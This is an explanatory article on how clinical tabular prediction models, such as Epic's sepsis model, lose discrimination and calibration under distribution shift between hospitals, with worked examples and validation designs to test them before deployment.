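# Testing clinical prediction models for distribution shift before use at a new hospital

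## Clinical tabular models and what distribution shift means

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of an outcome, such as death within 28 days, from a patient's hospital records. A clinical tabular model is a prediction model that uses a table with one row per patient and one column per measurement. Such models often perform worse on patients from another hospital or a later year than on the patients used to develop them. The usual reason is distribution shift, which means that the two groups of patients differ or that the relationship between the measurements and the outcome differs. A hospital that wants to use a model from elsewhere therefore needs to check beforehand whether its own patients differ in a way that affects the model's performance.

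### What the model reads and what it returns

A row might describe a 71-year-old with diabetes, a heart rate of 104, lactate of 2.9 mmol/L, creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL and two admissions in the past year. The US Veterans Health Administration runs a risk algorithm nationwide, and *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* sorts its columns into five groups: demographics, diagnoses, laboratory values and vital signs, pharmacy data, and use of health services. Nearly all of this comes from the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's digital record of a patient's tests, diagnoses, treatments and measurements. Omics tables are similar but can have thousands of columns, one for each gene or protein. During development, every row also includes the outcome, coded 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Once the model is in use, the outcome column is empty, and the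 model estimates the probability that the outcome is 1.

Hospitals use the number in different ways. Epic Systems, a large EHR vendor, offers a model for sepsis (organ damage from the body's response to infection) that 731 hospitals were running in August 2025. It gives every patient in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100, updates it every 15 minutes, and triggers an alert when the score passes a threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model at four US health systems. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another. Each system had tuned its own copy to local records, so the comparison is not of one fixed model at four sites. Still, if the site that needed a threshold of 14 used 37 instead, it would miss many of the cases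 it expected to catch.

Some uses need only a ranking of patients, while others need accurate probabilities. A nurse with time to phone twenty discharged patients needs only a score that ranks the right twenty at the top. A doctor who tells a patient "your risk is 15%" needs that figure to be accurate. Comparing a surgical unit's deaths with the number a model predicted also requires accurate probabilities. Hospitals use EuroSCORE, a model of mortality after heart surgery, for this comparison, according to *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*.

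### Discrimination and calibration

Those uses rest on two properties that can come apart completely. Take ten patients, two of whom go on to have the outcome:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Outcome | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

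Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a patient with the outcome scores higher than one without it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here, the two patients with the outcome and the eight without it form 16 pairs. The patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk in every pair, so the AUROC is 1.

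The risks themselves are much too high. They add up to 5.5, so five or six patients should have the outcome, but only two do. An alert at 50% would go off for seven patients, five of whom don't have the outcome. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a model gives a risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the outcome. The AUROC doesn't reveal the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every risk from a cancer model by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no woman would then qualify for advanced surgery. Conversely, a model that gives all ten patients a risk of 20% is right on average but doesn't rank them.

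Two numbers summarise most of what goes wrong with calibration. Calibration-in-the-large is whether the predicted risks are right on average; in the example the average is 55% and the truth is 20%. The calibration slope is whether the predictions spread too widely or too little. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* obtains both from a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's own prediction:

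logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(predicted risk), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The fitted b is the calibration slope. To measure calibration-in-the-large, statisticians fix b at 1 and fit only a, which should be 0 and is negative when the predicted risks are too high overall. Suppose a model predicts a 90% risk for one group of patients and 10% for another, but the true risks are 75% and 25%. In the first group, the predicted odds are 9 to 1 and the true odds are 3 to 1. Since ln 9 is twice ln 3, and the second group mirrors the first, the slope is 0.5. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too modest. The ten patients above have no usable slope because the predictions separate their outcomes perfectly, which makes the fitted b go to infinity. This is one of several reasons not to judge calibration on ten patients. Even when a = 0 and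 b = 1, the predictions can be wrong at some risk levels, so statisticians also plot predicted against observed risk.

Real models can also rank patients well but misjudge their risk. When Van Calster, Collins and colleagues checked ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, it had an AUROC of 0.91 and a calibration slope of 0.93, but 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. Surgeons often use a 10% threshold with ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer properly treated. That trade-off holds only if about 10% of women with a predicted risk of 10% actually have cancer.

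A model that overstates risk can also lead to overtreatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million UK patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011 (AUROC 0.776 against 0.771) but overstated their risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

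### The joint distribution and the three kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of inputs X and outcome Y occurs among a hospital's patients. Distribution shift is a systematic difference in P(X,Y) between the development hospital, where the team built the model, and the deployment hospital, where somebody wants to use it. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* excludes chance variation, which occurs even between two samples from the same hospital.

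The joint distribution splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The first line starts with the mix of patients the hospital sees, P(X), and then applies the risk for patients with those inputs, P(Y|X), which a prediction model tries to learn. The second line starts with how common the outcome is, P(Y), and then describes the inputs of patients with and without it, P(X|Y). Both are always true, but one may better match cause and effect in a given clinical problem. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) assign diagnosis to the second in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, since a disease causes its symptoms. Predicting a future event from a patient's present state usually fits the first.

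Now suppose a team builds a model at hospital A, where 20% of patients have the outcome, and wants to use it at hospital B, where 5% do. Those two percentages do not settle what kind of shift this is. To see why, shrink the row to a single yes/no laboratory test. At A the test is positive in 90% of patients with the outcome and in 10% of those without. The model learns from this that a positive patient has a 69% risk and a negative one 2.7%. Hospital B can arrive at its 5% by quite different routes:

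| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | B, covariate shift | B, label shift | B, concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 200 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Test-positive patients | 260 | 35 | 140 | 260 |
| True risk if positive | 69% | 69% | 32% | 15% |
| True risk if negative | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Average risk from A's model | 20% | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| AUROC of A's model | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

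In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Hospital B sees far fewer test-positive patients than A, but patients with the same test result have the same risk at both hospitals, so the model's predicted risks remain correct. The AUROC still drops, because about half of B's patients with the outcome are in the large test-negative group, where the model cannot distinguish them from patients without the outcome. Patient mixes also differ between real hospitals. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) contrasts a hospital with younger patients and one whose patients tend to be older, using the eICU database, which covers more than 200,000 intensive care admissions in the United States. Comparing ages does not show whether a 60-year-old with the same laboratory values faces the same risk at both.

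In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. The textbook example, which *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) also uses, is a disease that is rarer at one hospital but presents in the same way. The AUROC does not change, but the predicted risks become wrong. Because the outcome is rarer at B, most positive tests there come from patients who will never have it, and a patient who tests positive has a 32% risk, while the model predicts 69%.

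*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) derives the general rule that these two columns illustrate. Discrimination depends on P(X|Y) and calibration on P(Y|X), so a shift that leaves one intact will typically damage the other. The covariate-shift column shows a somewhat favorable case, though. A's model stays calibrated there because it had the risk right for both test results, and a model that was right only on average at A could lose its calibration at B.

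Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that patients with the same recorded inputs face a different risk. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of a hospital with more aggressive early treatment, where fewer patients deteriorate from the same physiological state. Differences in unrecorded factors, such as a tumour's genetics, can also cause concept shift. In the last column, B's test results match A's, with 260 positives in every 1,000, but the model's average predicted risk for B is four times too high.

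The definitions of label shift and concept shift overlap because label shift also changes P(Y|X), as the fall from 69% to 32% shows. The clearest usage is to call a change in risk label shift when the new outcome frequency fully explains it, and concept shift when it does not. Authors use these terms inconsistently. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" and "target shift", and *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X), which most other authors would call concept shift. It helps to check which factor a paper holds fixed before applying its method.

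Real shifts mix the types. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought cases where both factors change were rarer than the pure ones, and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* takes the opposite view of how common they are, at least in medicine, and the sepsis data support it. Before the new model went live, sepsis incidence was 5.9% at the University of Michigan and 3.7% at Emory Healthcare, so P(Y) differed. The patients with sepsis probably differed too, since 39% of Michigan's sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% of Emory's.

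*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that nobody can meaningfully predict outcomes in the new data without some assumption about the kind of shift. A team at hospital B with no outcome data yet therefore has to assume one of the pure types or some restricted mixture, and that assumption can be wrong.

### The two kinds of model, and what "before deployment" covers

Analysts fit a task-specific model to a single prediction task, using only labelled patients from that task. The usual choices are logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs to a risk, and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Epic's first sepsis model used logistic regression, and its second used boosted trees.

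A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a very large number of tables, often simulated ones. It makes predictions for a new table by reading that table's labelled rows (the context rows), without refitting. Current examples include TabICLv2, Mitra-v2 and TabPFN-3.5. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the model accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns.

The model in the running example could be either. If it is a tabular foundation model, the data from hospital A serve as its context rows.

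"Before deployment" covers the period from the first look at a candidate model until its output reaches a clinician who might act on it. This includes comparing the two hospitals' data. It also includes external validation, which means measuring the finished model on patients from a place, cohort or period that played no part in building it. Internal validation, such as cross-validation on hospital A's patients, is no substitute. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) explain in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that when the training and test patients come from the same sample, there is no shift between them to detect.

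Local adjustment is also part of this stage. All four health systems in the sepsis study tuned the new model on their own past records before switching it on. Afterwards, the old model kept scoring patients in the background without alerting anyone. A hospital can run a new model silently in the same way before relying on its scores. Monitoring for decline once clinicians are using the model is a later task with its own problems.

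## Why a model loses accuracy at another hospital

A prediction model summarises patterns in its development data. Patterns that come from disease should hold anywhere, but others come from which patients the original hospital admits, what its staff measure and how they treat people, all of which may differ at another hospital. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner's probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, the first of its kind, failed on data from elsewhere. They argue that model builders should normally expect such failures.

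### A different event rate

Suppose that hospitals A (20% of patients with the outcome) and B (5%) differ by pure label shift, and that the model's alert has a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of patients with the outcome) and a specificity of 80% (it stays silent for 80% of those without). Both figures depend only on P(X|Y), so they carry over to B unchanged. The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, does not:

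| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| With the outcome | 200 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Without the outcome | 800 | 950 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 | 190 |
| All alerts | 320 | 230 |
| PPV | 50% | 17% |

A nurse at hospital A answers two alerts for each real case, while a nurse at hospital B answers almost six. The AUROC is the same at both hospitals because pure label shift does not change it.

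The model is miscalibrated at B, and its predicted odds are wrong by the same factor for every patient. The odds of the outcome are 0.25 at A (20 to 80) and 0.053 at B (5 to 95), so each patient's true odds at B are 0.21 times the predicted odds. For example, a patient at B with a predicted risk of 50% has a true risk of 17%. Since ln 0.21 is about −1.56, a model that was well calibrated at A would have a calibration-in-the-large of −1.56 at B, and its calibration slope would still be 1.

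Hospitals rarely differ only in event rate. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems. At Oregon Health & Science University, 6.4% of the analysed encounters involved sepsis, and the threshold that caught 60% of those cases had a specificity of 88% and a PPV of 26%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% involved sepsis, so the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of about 8%. The PPV there was 20%, because the model separated patients with and without sepsis better and reached a specificity of 96%.

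### A different mix of patients

A hospital's "case mix" is the distribution of age, other illnesses and severity among its patients. A difference in case mix alone is called covariate shift, and a model that predicted every patient's risk correctly at A stays calibrated at B under this shift. Van Amsterdam's proof also requires that every type of patient at B occurs at A. The AUROC can still rise or fall. In an extreme case, a ward might admit only patients who test positive on the single yes/no test from the previous section. A's model correctly gives each of them a risk of 69%, but its AUROC is 0.5 because they all get the same risk.

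A milder version of this happens in ordinary hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of Epic's second model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based group of nine hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.92 among patients whom the emergency department treated and sent home, and 0.75 among those it admitted. The model, hospitals and months were the same for both groups. Most people who go home are plainly not septic, while the admitted patients are nearly all ill and much harder to tell apart. A hospital that tested the model only on admitted patients would therefore report a far lower AUROC than one that included everybody, but the difference would not mean that the model had broken.

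For this reason, van Amsterdam considers a change in AUROC unremarkable when a model predicts a future event from present characteristics, and sees a marked change in calibration as a better reason to investigate. An analysis of 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models partly supports this. The relative change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts if case mix acts through the inputs in prognosis and through the outcome in diagnosis. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration results, so the analysis could not test the theory's predictions about calibration.

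A model is least reliable for kinds of patients that were rare in its development data, so even pure covariate shift can spoil its calibration. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) sorts the patients of an outside hospital into ten equal groups by their similarity to the development patients. At one hospital, the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome) rose gradually as similarity fell, then jumped in the least similar tenth. A model can therefore work well for most patients at a new hospital but fail for a small group that the development hospital rarely saw.

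### Which tests clinicians order

Clinicians order a lactate test when a patient worries them, so having a lactate value is itself a sign of risk. This is usually called informative missingness. Suppose that clinicians at hospital A order lactate for 25% of patients, and that the outcome occurs in half of these patients and 10% of the others. A model that knows only whether the test was ordered has an AUROC of 0.73 at A. Now suppose that hospital B's protocol requires a lactate test for every admission, and that 5% of its patients have the outcome. The same model predicts a 50% risk for every patient at B, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. The risk among patients with a lactate result is 50% at A but 5% at B. This difference is concept shift, and it damages both ranking and calibration.

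Some models appear to depend heavily on signs of clinicians' decisions. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models came close to published benchmarks using only administrative data and records of care-team activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes. It also cites an evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model, which had an AUROC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. The AUROC fell to 0.47, worse than guessing, when the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment.

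The second Epic model does better on this check, though the results disagree. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC at the four health systems fell by about 0.02. Dutta and colleagues found no loss when they cut off predictions at the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but cutting off at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Part of that fall may come from a change in which patients remained, since a measure that rises with the event rate went up at the same time. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues warn against reading such a difference as the exact contribution of clinical judgment. These tests are also done within a hospital, so they show how much a model depends on local ordering habits, and therefore how much accuracy it could lose elsewhere, but they don't measure that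 loss.

Slow laboratory results can leave patients without a usable score. Epic advises against using its second model's scores in the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available. Patients who became septic in that window had no usable score, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude them. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. At the threshold where the model detected 60% of the remaining Michigan cases, it therefore detected only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

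### Units, codes and software

Some hospitals report creatinine in mg/dL and many others in µmol/L, so the same result can be recorded as 1.4 or 124. If nobody converts the units, boosted trees trained at hospital A, which uses mg/dL, will place every patient at hospital B, which uses µmol/L, above their highest creatinine cut-off, and creatinine will no longer distinguish between patients. A logistic regression will multiply its creatinine weight by a number 88 times too large, so creatinine will outweigh the other inputs and most predicted risks will be near 100% (or near 0% if the weight is negative). Even if the patients at the two hospitals don't differ, both P(X) and P(Y|X) will differ in the data because the same recorded value means something different at each hospital.

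A model can lose accuracy when a new hospital uses different codes for the same test or drug. Lasko and colleagues note that hospitals may code equivalent laboratory tests differently even when they all use LOINC, the standard code list for those tests. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, a study of a kidney-injury model, reports a similar problem with drugs. All six of its sites recorded vancomycin injections with different sets of codes, and only the training site's coding seemed to give a signal strong enough for the model to pick up. A model treats a drug recorded under an unfamiliar code as one the patient never received, so the error is easy to miss.

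A new software system or billing rule can change the recorded data within one institution, as billing and recording changes did in the Brazilian renal registry. Omics laboratories have a similar problem with batch effects, which are differences between sets of measurements caused by the laboratory or the processing rather than by biology. These problems are easier to fix than a difference in patients, because somebody can correct the data mapping once they notice it.

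### How the hospital defines and records the outcome

If B counts cases by a different rule, the same patient can be a 1 at A and a 0 at B. That is concept shift by definition, and it can change the AUROC as well as the calibration. Dutta and colleagues measured its size by holding everything else fixed. They scored one model on one set of patients against three common definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
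|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting to Medicare | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The best and worst figures differ by 0.09, which is as large as many losses that people attribute to a change of hospital. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, even though it was trained on Sepsis-3 labels.

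This cause explains much of a well-known failure. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the AUROC was only 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the alerts were correct.

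In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use, and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The hospital, the outcome definition and the timing all changed between the two results, so nobody can tell from them how much each contributed to the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63.

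Wong and colleagues tested two versions of a sepsis model at four health systems, using the same written definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3) at each. The first version had the same coefficients everywhere, but its AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the health systems. The AUROC of the second version, which was tuned locally, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

The same outcome definition can mean different things at different hospitals. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* concerns a model that predicts who will stay in hospital for more than four days after lung surgery. One dataset counted the stay from the end of the operation, but the local hospital's data dictionary didn't specify when counting began or how stays were rounded. Discharge rules, chest tube management and bed availability also affect who stays longer than four days, so a long stay may reflect illness at one hospital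 and slow discharge at another.

### Treatment that changes the outcome

A model trained on hospital records predicts what happens to patients under the care they received there. Lasko and colleagues retell the case of a 1997 model of death from pneumonia, in which patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than others. They were more likely to survive because clinicians were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. The model was accurate for patients who got that care, but its builders wanted to use it to decide whom to send home, which would have been dangerous. By the same reasoning, it would understate the risk at a hospital that treats asthma patients with pneumonia on an ordinary ward. This is concept shift, and it worsens calibration first for the groups whose care differs. The AUROC also falls if the model ranks those patients' risk incorrectly relative to other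 patients.

Using a model can also cause such differences. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. Suppose it predicts a survival chance below 10% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital therefore withholds ECMO from them. More of them die, and the prediction looks right. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a model can harm patients in this way and keep good discrimination after deployment. The same paper proves that a model that is well calibrated before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because its use has not changed what happens to patients.

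Useful alerts can make a model look less accurate. If a warning leads to early antibiotics and the patient recovers, the alert is counted as a false alarm. A team at hospital B therefore needs to ask whether hospital A was already acting on the model, or on an earlier one, when it collected the data. If so, A's results include the effects of its response to the alerts.

### Features that mark the site

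Given enough data, a flexible model can learn that a particular machine took the X-ray, that the laboratory ran a test at the weekend or that a certain physician ordered it, all examples given by Lasko and colleagues. If the data come from several hospitals, the model can also infer which hospital a row came from and use that hospital's event rate as a predictor. These features improve predictions wherever the associations hold. At a hospital with different machines, rotas and doctors, they are uninformative or misleading, and both AUROC and calibration get worse.

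Many researchers call these features shortcuts and want to remove them. Lasko and colleagues partly disagree. Radiologists also want to know who ordered a film and why, and this information improves predictions. If unstable patterns are as common in clinical data as Lasko and colleagues suspect, removing them all could ruin a model. Yang and colleagues would instead ask when in a patient's care the team plans to use the model, and test it with only the information available then.

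Overfitting can also make a model less accurate at another hospital, but it is not a distribution shift. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its development sample, so it also does worse on new patients from the same hospital. Lasko and colleagues think that overfitting explains a noticeable share of reported transfer failures, which good internal validation would have revealed.

### How much models lose in practice

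The schizophrenia study by Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, shows overfitting and transfer loss side by side. The team took five international trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 patients, and used 217 baseline variables to predict who would be in remission after four weeks. They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which 0.5 is chance:

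| How the model was tested | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the same patients it was built from | 0.72 |
| On held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 |
| On patients from another trial | 0.54 |
| Built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 |

Two thirds of the fall in balanced accuracy that Chekroud and colleagues report, the part from 0.72 to 0.60, is overfitting and happens within a trial. The fall is therefore weaker evidence that models don't transfer than people often claim. Only three of the five models beat chance even on held-out patients from their own trial, so they had little real signal to lose in another trial. Remission rates also ranged from 24% in one trial to 47% in another. Balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off, so a change in the event rate can lower it even when the model ranks patients as well as before. Still, pooling four trials didn't help, and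 neither did random forests, a more flexible method. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients differed too much between trials, that the trials lacked the most useful data, such as social circumstances, or that outcomes depended on details of recruitment and treatment that don't vary within a single trial, so a model built on that trial cannot include them.

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) used four intensive care databases, one Dutch, one Swiss and two American, with 334,812 stays in total. They trained neural networks on sequences of measurements over time to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, then tested each network on the other databases. When networks were tested on data from the database they were trained on, the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.89. The largest drop was 0.21, when a kidney-injury model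 trained on the Dutch database was tested on the American eICU database.

The team had harmonised the variables beforehand, so differences in units and codes probably explain little of the loss in accuracy. The patients were very different, though. In the Dutch database, 72% of admissions were surgical, while in eICU 79% were medical. Kidney injury occurred in 19% of the Dutch stays and 38% of the eICU stays. Models trained on either of the two American databases transferred better, especially to the other. Models trained on three databases and tested on the fourth had about the same AUROC as the best single-database model, but they often overestimated risk. Five algorithms designed to favour patterns common to all hospitals did not consistently outperform ordinary training.

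A model can also perform worse than a locally trained one even when its AUROC is stable. The sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, the other American database, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV itself reached 0.824. MIMIC-IV's patients were easier to rank by risk, and the eICU model benefited much less from this than the local model did. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend training a local model for comparison wherever there are enough patients.

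Correcting for differences in case mix, often the first suspected cause of lost accuracy, may recover little of it. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* found that models generally did worse at other sites than at their own, and confirmed that the inputs were distributed differently. Reweighting the patients to remove that difference barely helped. This suggests concept shift, although reweighting also works poorly when two hospitals have few similar patients.

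### Models that transfer well

Some models lose little accuracy at a new hospital. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, trained a single model on data from many eICU hospitals and found that it transferred well to other hospitals, even compared with models retrained on each hospital's own data. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest this is because eICU covers 208 hospitals, so almost any new American hospital resembles at least one in the training data. Epic's readmission model also lost little accuracy. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled five studies with 145,595 patients and found an AUROC of 0.70, compared with the 0.73 that Epic had reported.

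Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) responded to Chekroud and colleagues in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* with a model that estimates the severity of depression from five variables, including neuroticism, general functioning and emotional abuse in childhood. They built it on 366 inpatients and tested it on nine other samples. The correlation between predicted and actual severity averaged 0.60 and never fell below 0.48. But their task was easier, because the model estimates current severity from traits closely tied to depression, while Chekroud and colleagues tried to predict how patients would respond to a drug weeks later.

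A model from another hospital may be the best one available, even if it is imperfect. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) compared ways of using outside data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases, varying the amount of local data. With very few local patients, the outside model worked best unchanged. With more, refitting it on local patients worked best, and with plenty, the outside data no longer helped.

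## Choosing the patients for a pre-deployment test

Some models in the previous section lost almost nothing at a new hospital, and one lost 0.21 of AUROC. A team at hospital B therefore has to test a model before using it, and the choice of test patients determines what the result means. Five designs are common:

| Test patients | What the result estimates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random split: a random share of the development patients | Performance on more patients from the same hospitals and years | Differences between hospitals or years |
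| Later period: the most recent patients at the development hospital | Performance there after practice and patients have changed | Other hospitals |
| Leave-one-hospital-out: each hospital in a pooled dataset in turn | How much performance varies between hospitals | Hospitals unlike those in the dataset |
| Past records of a hospital outside the development data | Performance of the finished model at that hospital | Differences between stored records and live data |
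| Silent run: live patients, with the scores hidden from staff | Performance on the data the model will really receive | What happens once clinicians act on the scores |

### Why a random split hides hospital differences

Suppose a team pools 1,000 patients from hospital A, 200 of whom have the outcome, with 1,000 from hospital B, 50 of whom do. It trains a model on a random 80% of the patients and tests it on the rest. The model learns only to distinguish the hospitals, perhaps from the units of creatinine, and gives every A patient a risk of 20% and every B patient 5%. Its AUROC on the test patients will be about 0.67, because most patients with the outcome come from A and more than half of those without it come from B. Its predicted risks will also closely match the outcome rates at each hospital. Yet its AUROC within either hospital is 0.5, and it has learned nothing that would help predict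 outcomes at a third hospital.

A random split does not test for distribution shift between hospitals because it puts patients from both hospitals in both the training and test sets, so whatever the model learns about a hospital still holds in the test.

Splitting patients by date tests a model against real changes over time. *A scoring system derived from electronic health records* used admissions from 2010 to 2014 to build a score that predicts the failure of non-invasive ventilation (breathing support through a mask). The score's AUROC was 0.81 on those patients and 0.80 on admissions from 2015 and 2016. This is good evidence that the score keeps working over time at the hospitals in the study's database, but weak evidence about any other hospital.

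### Leaving out one hospital at a time

If the development data cover several hospitals, the developers can leave out one hospital, repeat every modelling step on the others, and test the resulting model on the one left out. They do this for each hospital in turn, then build the final model on data from all the hospitals. Statisticians call this internal-external validation, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends it over a single geographic split, which uses only part of the data for development. Omics researchers do the same but leave out whole studies instead of hospitals.

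The spread of the results across hospitals matters as much as their average. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports this test for a model that predicts complications around birth. The AUROC averaged 0.82 and the calibration slope 0.95, and neither varied between hospitals more than chance would explain. Calibration-in-the-large averaged 0.04, close to the ideal of 0, but 83% of its variation between hospitals was beyond chance. The model ranked patients about equally well everywhere but misjudged the average risk at one or more hospitals. The developers trace most of the variation to one hospital and suggest its small sample may be the reason. The 83% figure already allows for sampling error, though, so a real difference at that hospital is also possible.

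A small drop in performance in this kind of test can be reassuring only about similar hospitals. In *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka*, the AUROC fell from 0.769 on the patients used for development to 0.753 when each of four hospitals, all in the same city, was used in turn as the test set. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* warns that the method doesn't guarantee that a model will transfer to care settings absent from the dataset. The developers also usually run the test themselves, so it lacks the independence of an outside evaluation, as *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* points out.

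Hospital B usually can't run this test, because it has the finished model but not A's patients. Its best starting point is its own past records. A good result at a third hospital, C, is only indirect evidence about B. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, ask that test patients represent the target hospital in case mix, in outcome risk, and in how and when staff measure the inputs. In practice, that means including every recent patient the model would have scored, not a convenient subset.

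### Errors that inflate the result

Four mistakes can make a model look better than it is, and some of them survive a move to B's own records:

| Error | Usual effect on AUROC | Possible with B's past records? | Possible in a silent run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patient is in both training and test data | Up | Only if B's patients are also in the training data or context rows | Only if B's patients are also in the training data or context rows |
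| Preprocessing or feature selection uses all the data | Up | No, if the team fixes the model first | No, if the team fixes the model first |
| Inputs include variables recorded after the outcome | Up | Yes | No |
| The analysis excludes patients whom staff could not exclude live | Usually up, sometimes down | Yes | Yes, when analysts pick the patients afterwards |

A hospital table often has one row per admission, so a random split of rows can put one person's admissions on both sides. The model can then rely partly on identifying the patient instead of predicting the outcome. This risk is common. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed MIMIC-IV data containing 422,534 admissions from 180,640 people. The study split the admissions by date, then removed from the later sets anyone who also appeared in the training set. A tabular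 foundation model needs the same separation between the patients in its context rows and those in the test rows.

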